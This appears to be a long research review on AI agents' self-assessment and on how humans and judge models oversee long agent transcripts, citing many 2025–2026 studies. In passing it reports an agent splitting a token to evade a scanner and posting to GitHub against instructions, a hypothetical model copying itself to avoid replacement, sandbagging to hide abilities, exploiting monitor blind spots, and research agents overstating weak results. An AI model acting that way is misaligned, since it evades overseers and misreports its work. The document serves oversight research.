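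The correction also depends on known outcomes. An ECE of 0.01 is lower than anyone should expect on new tasks, because luck alone would typically move the success rate on 100 new tasks by about four points. The numbers a and b also may not carry over to other kinds of work. Suppose a developer fits them on 15-minute tasks and then gives the agent week-long tasks, on which it succeeds 10% of the time while its raw scores stay as high as before. The corrected estimates will still average about 35%, so the agent is again overconfident, by 25 points. To refit the correction, the developer would need many correctly graded week-long runs, but nobody can grade many runs of that length. Correcting for rare safety failures is harder still, because a test that records no failures provides no examples to fit the correction to.

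### Asking the agent while it works

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed in the end. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the model got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

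The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Their ability to tell the two apart therefore improved over the first few steps, then fell below its starting level as their confidence on the failed tasks caught up. Most of the OpenAI models got modestly better at telling success from failure as they worked.

The rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues found seems to contradict the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues saw. One possible reason is that Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge a half-finished job, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the job. The models and tasks also differed, and neither experiment separates these possible causes. For now, a developer can't assume that an agent's confidence will rise or fall during a run, let alone that the change is informative.

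Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows that overconfidence affects what models do. They offered each model nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. On average, a model that accepted everything would break even, and one that predicted its own success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Every model saw the results of its earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly nothing. Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious in general, without getting any better at telling which contracts it could complete. Every model's choices were close to rational given the probabilities it had stated, so the bad decisions came from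 errors in those probabilities.

### Overrating is common but not universal

An appendix to *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of whether agents can keep to a requested working time, describes newer, preliminary experiments. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, using only its compiled version and documentation, and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these scores with the results of hidden tests.

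Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. Their scores for themselves were often about 80 and had little relation to how well they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when it scored less than 50 on the tests. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

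The researchers asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to print a score before they stopped work, but asked Sol and Opus 5 in a separate message afterwards, so the newer models' results may differ partly because of how they were asked. Sol and Opus 5 can fairly be compared, but Opus 5 was much better at the task, with 96.8% accuracy against Sol's 82.0%. An agent that averages 96.8% can't overrate itself by more than 3.2 points on average. If it gave itself 86 every time, it would underrate itself on these programs and overrate itself on harder ones. The results for the source code of the PHP programming language, the one program both agents did very badly on, hint at this. Both gave themselves about 70, and their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

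Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a similar pattern when they asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 how long the work would take. Both models estimated about an hour and a half for most programs, regardless of how long the work actually took. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar estimates were about four times too long. An agent's average estimate may therefore be right only because its tasks happen to take about as long as it usually predicts.

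### Why models overrate their work

Models may be overconfident about their own work because they favour their own output. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches, with 25 patches in each comparison. Both judges preferred the patches by GPT-5.2-Codex, which had worked more often across the full set of tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Both judges also overestimated the other model's work, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

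A model may also trust an answer more when the conversation presents the answer as its own. Chat models receive text in which each message is marked as coming from the user or from the assistant, meaning the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Across six open-weight models, average confidence was between 16 and 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked for the estimate. For GPT-5.2 the difference was between 8 and 22 points. The well-known tendency of chat models to agree with the user would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

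In the main experiment, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn instead of using answers the model had chosen. The effect therefore came from the label, not from the model recognizing its own style or repeating its own mistake. Because three of every four inserted answers were wrong, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. However, calibration also improved on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

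Developers therefore have a simple but partial remedy, which is to show the model its work as if it came from the user. Even when the work was labeled as the user's, the models' confidence in the four options, of which only one can be right, added up to between 135% and 243% on average. The reviewers in the coding experiment overestimated the patch's chances of success by 34 to 55 points, even though it was presented to them as another agent's work.

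Kaddour and colleagues suggest a different cause, anchoring, in which a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the judging agent estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the patch would need the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine, which would be hard to know without looking it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Anchoring would explain why discrimination tended to fall after the work, and why looking for bugs brought Claude's AUROC back up to 0.64. It can't explain most of the overconfidence, which was there before any patch existed. Gemini's average estimate even fell from 99% to 77% once it had a patch to review.

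The best evidence about what causes overconfidence in general points to training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this further training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by about 4 points, but ECE rose by 13, and using the chat format added nearly 3 more. As a possible explanation, they cite earlier work by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not the answers are right. Training may therefore teach a model to sound sure. This is strong evidence about short questions with known answers. Repeating the comparison on agents would be hard, because a base model that can't follow instructions can't do much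 agent work.

Confidence may also not be the best rating to ask models for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several things, including how much effort the task had taken and their ability to do it. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 AUROC points (where chance is 50), though picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, and ability and confidence on factual recall tasks.

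These tasks were short, so the finding may not hold for agents, but it suggests that a model's answers can contain information about its failures that is missing from its stated confidence and that recalibrating the confidence score could not recover. Making full use of this information again requires ground truth. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues averaged all the ratings, their predictions were worse than with confidence alone. The predictions improved when they used known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each rating.

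### Research agents whose own reviewers rejected the work

An accurate verdict is useful only if the agent acts on it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to produce papers worthy of a top AI conference, and they were told to get AI reviews of their drafts from a helper agent and outside tools. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers. In dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. Those reviews also raised many of the faults that the original human authors later found when they gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

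So these agents didn't overrate their work in the way the coding agents did, but they did little about the bad reviews. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They stopped with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent, though the papers didn't meet their own bar for success. The final papers still presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When the researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all of these failures recurred.

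In the contract experiment, models acted almost rationally on their own estimates, but they only had to accept or decline. A research agent that gets a bad review has to think of something better to do. A developer who claims that an agent is reliable because it reviews its own work would therefore need to show both that the reviews are accurate and that the agent responds to them well.

Two bad papers can't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. Testing this would require giving the same reviewer some good papers and seeing whether it accepted them. The human grades may be biased, since the original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the papers unambiguously poor.

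### Asking a model about its own conduct

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation and ask a model what it would do or which action is right. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model will behave.

They give the example of a model that its developer is about to replace. In the questionnaire version, a short text tells the model that it will be retired tomorrow in favour of a version with more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself to avoid this. Then it asks whether the model would do so. An agent at a real company would instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a model update due the next day, and a folder of deployment files. It would have to work out for itself that it was about to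 be replaced, and nobody would list copying itself as an option. It could also end up copying itself gradually, through steps that each look harmless, and it would have tools, a memory and room to plan that the model answering the questionnaire lacks. For the questionnaire to measure safety, the model's answers would have to match how the agent would behave despite all these differences.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models behaved differently in chat than as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when working as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. This is good evidence that chat behaviour doesn't carry over reliably. It is less direct evidence about questionnaires,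 because they ask a model to predict or judge what it would do instead of testing whether it refuses a request. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

The best reply is that a questionnaire can predict behaviour without resembling the situation it is about. A personality questionnaire looks nothing like a party, but psychologists can check whether people who score high on extraversion are more outgoing. Developers could likewise compare models' answers with what agents built on them do in realistic tests. The contract experiment gives this reply some support, since the models' stated probabilities did predict their choices. But in that experiment the model stated a probability and made its choice in the same conversation, about the same task, whereas a questionnaire has to predict what an agent will do months later,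 in situations that nobody has described to the model.

So the reply shows how a questionnaire could be shown to be trustworthy, and whoever uses one is responsible for doing that. Until then, a bad answer should count for more than a good one. If a model says that it would copy itself to avoid replacement, the developer has learned something worth investigating with very little effort. A denial may show only that the model knows which answer people want.

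An agent's account of what it did is easier to verify than its prediction of what it would do, because the account can be compared with a transcript. The OpenAI agent that split up an authentication token to get past a scanner described this in its own comments. A developer could ask every agent at the end of a run which instructions it had broken, and measure the detection rate on runs where people had already established the answer. The coding results are a reason not to assume a high rate, but they might be too pessimistic, since an agent needs no special skill to notice that it broke a page limit, while an agent that writes a subtle bug may lack the skill to see it. None of the coding experiments covers a model that gives a false answer on purpose.

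Poor self-knowledge offers some protection against one kind of deception. Suppose a model tries to hide a dangerous ability by deliberately scoring 50% on a test it expects to pass at 90%. To hit its target, it has to get some questions wrong on purpose and know which of the others it will get right. If its true ability is 70%, it will also fail some questions by accident and score well below 50%, which Barkan and colleagues think testers could probably detect. They warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models. Better calibration would make models' ratings of their own work more useful to developers, but it would also make a deliberately low score harder to spot.

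## Experiments on people checking agents' work

Since models are poor judges of their own work, developers also need people to check it. With long runs, the first obstacle is reading time. Assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read the six-day research run that Pilditch and colleagues analyzed, and keeping pace with the agents would take about 16 full-time readers. Both figures are probably too low, because 250 words a minute is a normal speed for prose and most people read code and logs more slowly.

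A reviewer could read only the main agent's text, which is 11% of the total and would take about 72 hours, but this would leave out everything the helper agents did. Reading a random tenth of the transcript would take 65 hours. If a fault shows in only one passage, the reviewer would have a one in ten chance of reaching it and would still have to notice it.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people notice a fault when they have very little to read. They recruited 44 people with at least basic Python skills and analyzed the results of 36, excluding six who took part in a pilot and two with incomplete sessions. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a member's charges. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each participant got two correct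 functions, two with a silent defect and two with a visible failure. Because everyone saw all three kinds, differences in results between the kinds can't come from differences between people.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, and they did not catch the silent defects.

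Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first three tasks was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so their confidence would have given a manager almost no indication of whether the defect was fixed.

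Most participants did more than the required checks. The researchers went through the logs to see how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks only | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
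| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In about four of every five failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. For example, the agent's function for adding up charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who reran the example from the instructions, or asked the agent to "check" its code, might see nothing wrong. A test with a cancelled charge would look sensible but also miss the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, the participant has to consider how this function could go wrong.

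The 39% includes only defects that participants fixed. They also recognized four that they couldn't fix, which brings the detection rate to 45%. Someone who read a random tenth of a long transcript and noticed faults at that rate would find a fault confined to one passage about 4.5% of the time.

However, the rate depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another function, the agent's code merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that defect, yet average confidence on the task was still 4.08. The rule of three has to allow for faults that a checker misses, so a developer cannot apply it with one detection rate for every kind of fault. After 3,000 tests in which the checker found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.13% at the 75% detection rate measured on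 refunds and 1.2% at the 8% rate measured on class times.

The comparison with visible failures shows less than it might seem to, because participants had little opportunity to ignore those failures. A comment explained each one, and participants couldn't hand in the function until it passed. If a visible failure made them more careful afterwards, the effect may have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

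Feedback seems to have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success on silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks addressed the requirements of the task. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from suspicion, since one participant said the results made them expect a trap. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

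Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The thoroughness ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people used the scale differently. A company deciding how far to trust a review might learn more by asking what the reviewer checked than by asking how sure the reviewer is.

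### A display that made people surer

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if the software showed them the agent's work more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web while the user watches or steers. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

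The researchers first watched people use the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but didn't pursue them.

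The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on finished runs. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text with links to evidence, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations point to a problem with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and an outline of the plan won't show that error.

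For the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a new display. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and was linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one, and two answers in each set were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
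| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 out of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught no more errors with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a detection rate of 54%. The gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the old display.

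Twelve people are too few to settle much. The 95% interval for the time saved on wrong answers includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error only just excludes it. The new display plausibly explains the extra confidence, though. The researchers wrote it by hand to imitate an automatic summary, and they based it on the agent's account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. A safety reviewer who reads a summary based on what an agent says it did would have the same problem.

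### How programmers check agents at work

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but little is known about how people oversee agents in their everyday work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 programmers who used coding agents in their jobs. Twelve of the programmers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe work with older agents.

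These programmers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, drafted a plan with it, and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. They did most of their checking afterwards, and they described several shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent, and one felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers.

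The other experiments show how each of these shortcuts can fail. The silent defects all passed the tests, and a reasonable plan reassured people about the web agent's wrong answers. Kaddour and colleagues found that when models from three companies agreed on whether a coding task would succeed, they were usually wrong.

The interviews are good evidence that experienced people take these shortcuts, but the researchers didn't check anyone's work, so they couldn't measure how many faults get through. Not everyone took the shortcuts. One programmer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him or her to know how it worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a fault would do little harm, so the shortcuts may often be sensible. The programmers had also kept the tasks small, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that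 this is why they could do without watching the agent. People can't keep the task small in the same way when an agent works for six days.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that using agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. It is a position paper and contains no new experiment.

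Mitchell and colleagues start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does most of a job, the operator gets less practice but still has to take over in unusual situations, when the job is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues think that agents make this worse. An agent produces more text than its user can follow and keeps asking for permission, so the user starts approving requests without reading them. The user also does less of the underlying work and slowly loses the skill to judge it. If the company then trains its next model on users' approvals, the model may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

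The early steps have good support. People miss faults while remaining active and confident, and the interviewed programmers said they understood the agent's code less well than their own. The evidence for a gradual loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, as evidence that oversight ability declines. But those interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show a decline. The effect on training is a prediction.

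Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers a weak test of the claim that using agents makes people worse at checking. If the claim were true, frequent users should have found fewer silent defects, but experience with agents had no clear relationship with success at finding them. This doesn't refute the claim, because 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with. A proper test would follow the same people for months and give them comparable faults to find at the start and end.

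Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions while the person is still trying to follow them, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. In the programming experiment, participants improved after feedback, which suggests that people can adapt when someone tells them what they missed. In ordinary use, though, people may not discover a silent defect for months, if ever.

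### What carries over to safety review

A safety reviewer differs from most of these participants in training and motivation. Only 7 of the 36 people in the programming experiment called themselves advanced programmers, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. A reviewer whose job is to find dangerous behaviour would presumably try harder. Some dangerous behaviour is also easier to recognize than a subtle bug. For example, OpenAI's agent posted to GitHub after being told to use only Slack, and a reviewer who reached that part of the transcript could have seen the problem without special skill.

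In other ways, the experiments were easier than safety review. Participants had one short function or one answer to check against a written statement of what it should do. Half of the functions that passed the automatic checks had a defect, while a safety reviewer may read hundreds of harmless transcripts before reaching a bad one. This difference would be serious if a single correct task really is enough to make people less careful.

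The researchers also planted the faults in fixed places, and no opponent tried to keep the participants from finding them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could misbehave there. A detection rate measured on planted bugs is weak evidence of the rate for faults that an agent has hidden deliberately, which would probably be lower.

These differences could make a safety team's detection rate higher or lower, so neither 45% nor 54% is a reliable estimate of it. But the finding that a reviewer's effort and confidence are poor substitutes for a measured rate still applies to safety teams.

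### Experts, targeted checks and better tools

Companies could use better reviewers, as more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But the last figure is 8 of 14 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 82%.

Experts in another field did no better than the average participant in that experiment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. They rarely changed their own ratings after disagreeing with the AI system, so even a fault an expert notices may not affect the final decision.

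Experts may also disagree about what counts as a fault. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 data analyses for major errors in method, without knowing that AI agents had done them. Three reviewers checked each analysis. Their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so whether an analysis passed depended in part on who reviewed it. Nobody had planted faults in these analyses, so we can't tell which reviewers were right.

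If five people independently checked each function, each with the success rate measured for that function's silent defect, at least one of them would fix the defect about 82% of the time on average, up from 39% for a single person. For the defect in class times, the figure would be only 35% even with five reviewers. People tend to miss the same difficult faults, so extra reviewers help least with the faults that a developer most needs them to catch. Having five people read the six-day research run would also take 3,250 hours.

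Targeted checks look more promising. Participants who tested a risk specific to the task fixed 26 of 40 silent defects, while nearly all of those who made only generic checks failed. But the participants chose their own checks, and the ones who thought of a good test may simply have been better programmers. An experiment could show whether the checks themselves help by giving a random half of the reviewers a list of specific risks to test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest software that points out which requirements nobody has tested, but they didn't try it. Someone would still have to identify the right risks, which is harder for an agent with many tools than for a function that adds up charges.

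The results for tools are mixed so far. The new display for the web agent saved some time but didn't help people catch more errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-generated assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs, and tested whether explanations in plain English helped. The programmers accurately judged about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. The explanations made no difference overall. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because a tired reviewer won't read an explanation closely and the explanation itself may be wrong. Tools that use AI to search transcripts could at least reduce the reading, though they would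 need testing too.

In all four experiments with known faults, people found or correctly judged about half of them (between 44% and 54%). Researchers avoid faults that everyone or no one would find, which pushes the results towards the middle, so these figures don't establish a general rate at which people catch faults. A claim that a system is safe enough to deploy would need a test of trained safety reviewers on long agent transcripts with known faults, and none of the four experiments included one.

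A company could make this measurement on its own staff by planting known errors in agents' output and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues propose this as one remedy, with a break or more training for reviewers who miss the errors. If a company planted 100 faults among the transcripts its reviewers normally read and they caught 45, the detection rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 35% and 55%. At the lower figure, finding no real faults in 3,000 transcripts would support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.1% it would support if reviewers caught every fault. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working towards the score. Reviewers who learn what planted faults look like could get very good at finding them while missing other faults.

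## Experiments on AI systems that read transcripts

People can't read every long transcript, so developers often have another language model read them first. This judge model flags suspicious transcripts, and people read only those. How well this supports a safety claim depends on how many faults the judge misses and how many harmless transcripts it flags.

### How a judge model works

Someone writes a rubric that defines the fault and describes mild and serious cases. Software gives the rubric and a transcript to the judge, which returns a label or a score, usually with an explanation. The software passes every transcript that scores above a chosen threshold to a person, who makes the final decision. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), for example, judges scored coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). A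 company can lower the threshold to catch more faults, but its staff will have more transcripts to read.

The judge also needs to be given the part of the transcript that contains the fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in scripted runs of a simulated support desk. Four of the fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small judge model that received only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. These rates don't measure detection, because the judge received identical text for the fault-free version of each run and flagged those versions just as often.

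When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every run that had one of these four faults and none of 100 clean runs. The runs were short and artificial, so they don't show how well a judge would do on real transcripts. Still, the result shows that a detection rate means little unless the tester also reports how often the judge flags clean transcripts.

### When almost every flag is false

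Suppose a judge detects 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, at a company where one transcript in 10,000 is bad. In a million transcripts, the judge will flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged transcripts, or about one in 106, are bad.

In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes to check each run of an industrial AI system for made-up information. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 42 working weeks to check the 10,094 flags and would come across a real case roughly every two days. Reviewers would have little reason to stay alert, since someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment may have become less careful after a single correct task. If reviewers recognize only 45%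 of the real cases among the flags, the process will catch 43% of bad transcripts, even though the judge flagged 95%. Reviewers may do better if the judge's flag marks the right passage.

For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. By the rule of three, a developer would need a judge to review about 31,600 clean transcripts with no false flags to show that its rate is that low. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

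Measured false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a human check of an older AI judge's verdicts on replies from assistants that remember earlier tasks. The judge flagged 175 of the 177 unsafe replies but also 112 of the 678 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 17%. In this sample, 61% of the flags were right, because a fifth of the replies were unsafe. If one reply in 10,000 were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 1,700 would be right. The share of correct flags in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share in use, unless unsafe replies are equally common in both.

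### Transect and the 13-million-token run

Transect, free software that Pilditch and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute released in October 2026, helps people navigate a transcript instead of giving them only a verdict. The evaluator writes a list of activities and defines each one. Some of Transect's scanners extract facts already in the record, such as when the agent launched a helper. Others call a judge model to label what the agent was doing. Transect puts the results on a single timeline and links each label to the turn it came from, so a reviewer can open the passage and check the label.

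Pilditch and colleagues tried it on the six-day research run, in which helper agents did most of the work. The judge labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Reviewing and writing up the paper used about three quarters of the tokens, while coming up with solutions used a tiny fraction. This suggests the agent spent its effort polishing the paper instead of finding new ideas, as Kirgis and colleagues had also concluded.

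But the judge could give each output only one main label, so it may have missed ideas that came up in the middle of other work. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The same caution applies to safety, because a transcript with no turn labelled "tried to leave the sandbox" may still contain an attempt that the judge labelled as debugging.

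Transect can run one judge once, run it several times, or combine several different models. In the case study, one judge's five labels for each output usually agreed, which shows that they are stable but not that they are correct. Pilditch and colleagues add that even different models can agree because they share an error. This caution matters here because the judge was Claude Opus 4.7, which they also name as the agent's model. (Kirgis and colleagues name Opus 4.8, which belongs to the same family.)

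Transect can also send doubtful labels to a second model for review, but that model sees the first answer and may be influenced by it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on the same runs with and without a cue suggesting an answer. In the most common failure, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then changed its verdict to match the cue.

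### Judges that agree on the wrong step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to check judges without relying on anyone's opinion of the transcript. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent and rebuilt the agent's working environment as it stood at various steps. From each step they let the agent continue many times and measured how often it succeeded. If it succeeded in 60% of continuations from step 20 but only 10% from step 21, it lost most of its chances at step 21. They call the step with the largest drop in success rate the decisive step. They needed about 331 continuations per failed run to find it.

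The researchers then gave four OpenAI models the transcripts, along with ten from successful runs, and asked each model to name the first mistake, if there was one.

| Judge | Same answer in three passes | Successful runs in which it reported a mistake | Failed runs in which it named the decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 47 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 47 |
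| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 47 |
| o3 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 47 |

The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other on 52 of the 57 runs but hardly ever named the decisive step, so a developer who used agreement as a test of quality would have trusted them by mistake. Shen and colleagues checked 95 of the steps that judges had named and found that the agent's chance of success had not dropped at 64 of them.

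Some of the judges' reports of mistakes in successful runs may be accurate, because the mistake did no harm or the agent later repaired it. A human annotator also did poorly, naming the decisive step in only two of the 30 failed runs they labelled. But a developer who takes a judge's label as the reason for a failure will usually be wrong. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent at the measured turning point would raise its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at the step a judge labelled would not help.

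### Judges compared with human experts

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons on long runs. It recorded agents using ordinary desktop software on 305 tasks, some with hundreds of steps, and divided each task into an average of nine subgoals. Trained annotators marked which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This took 5 to 20 hours per task. A second person labelled each run independently, which shows how well humans agree.

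The scores below are macro-F1 scores for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one, so a judge that always gives the common answer scores badly.

| Question about each step | Judge | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
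| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

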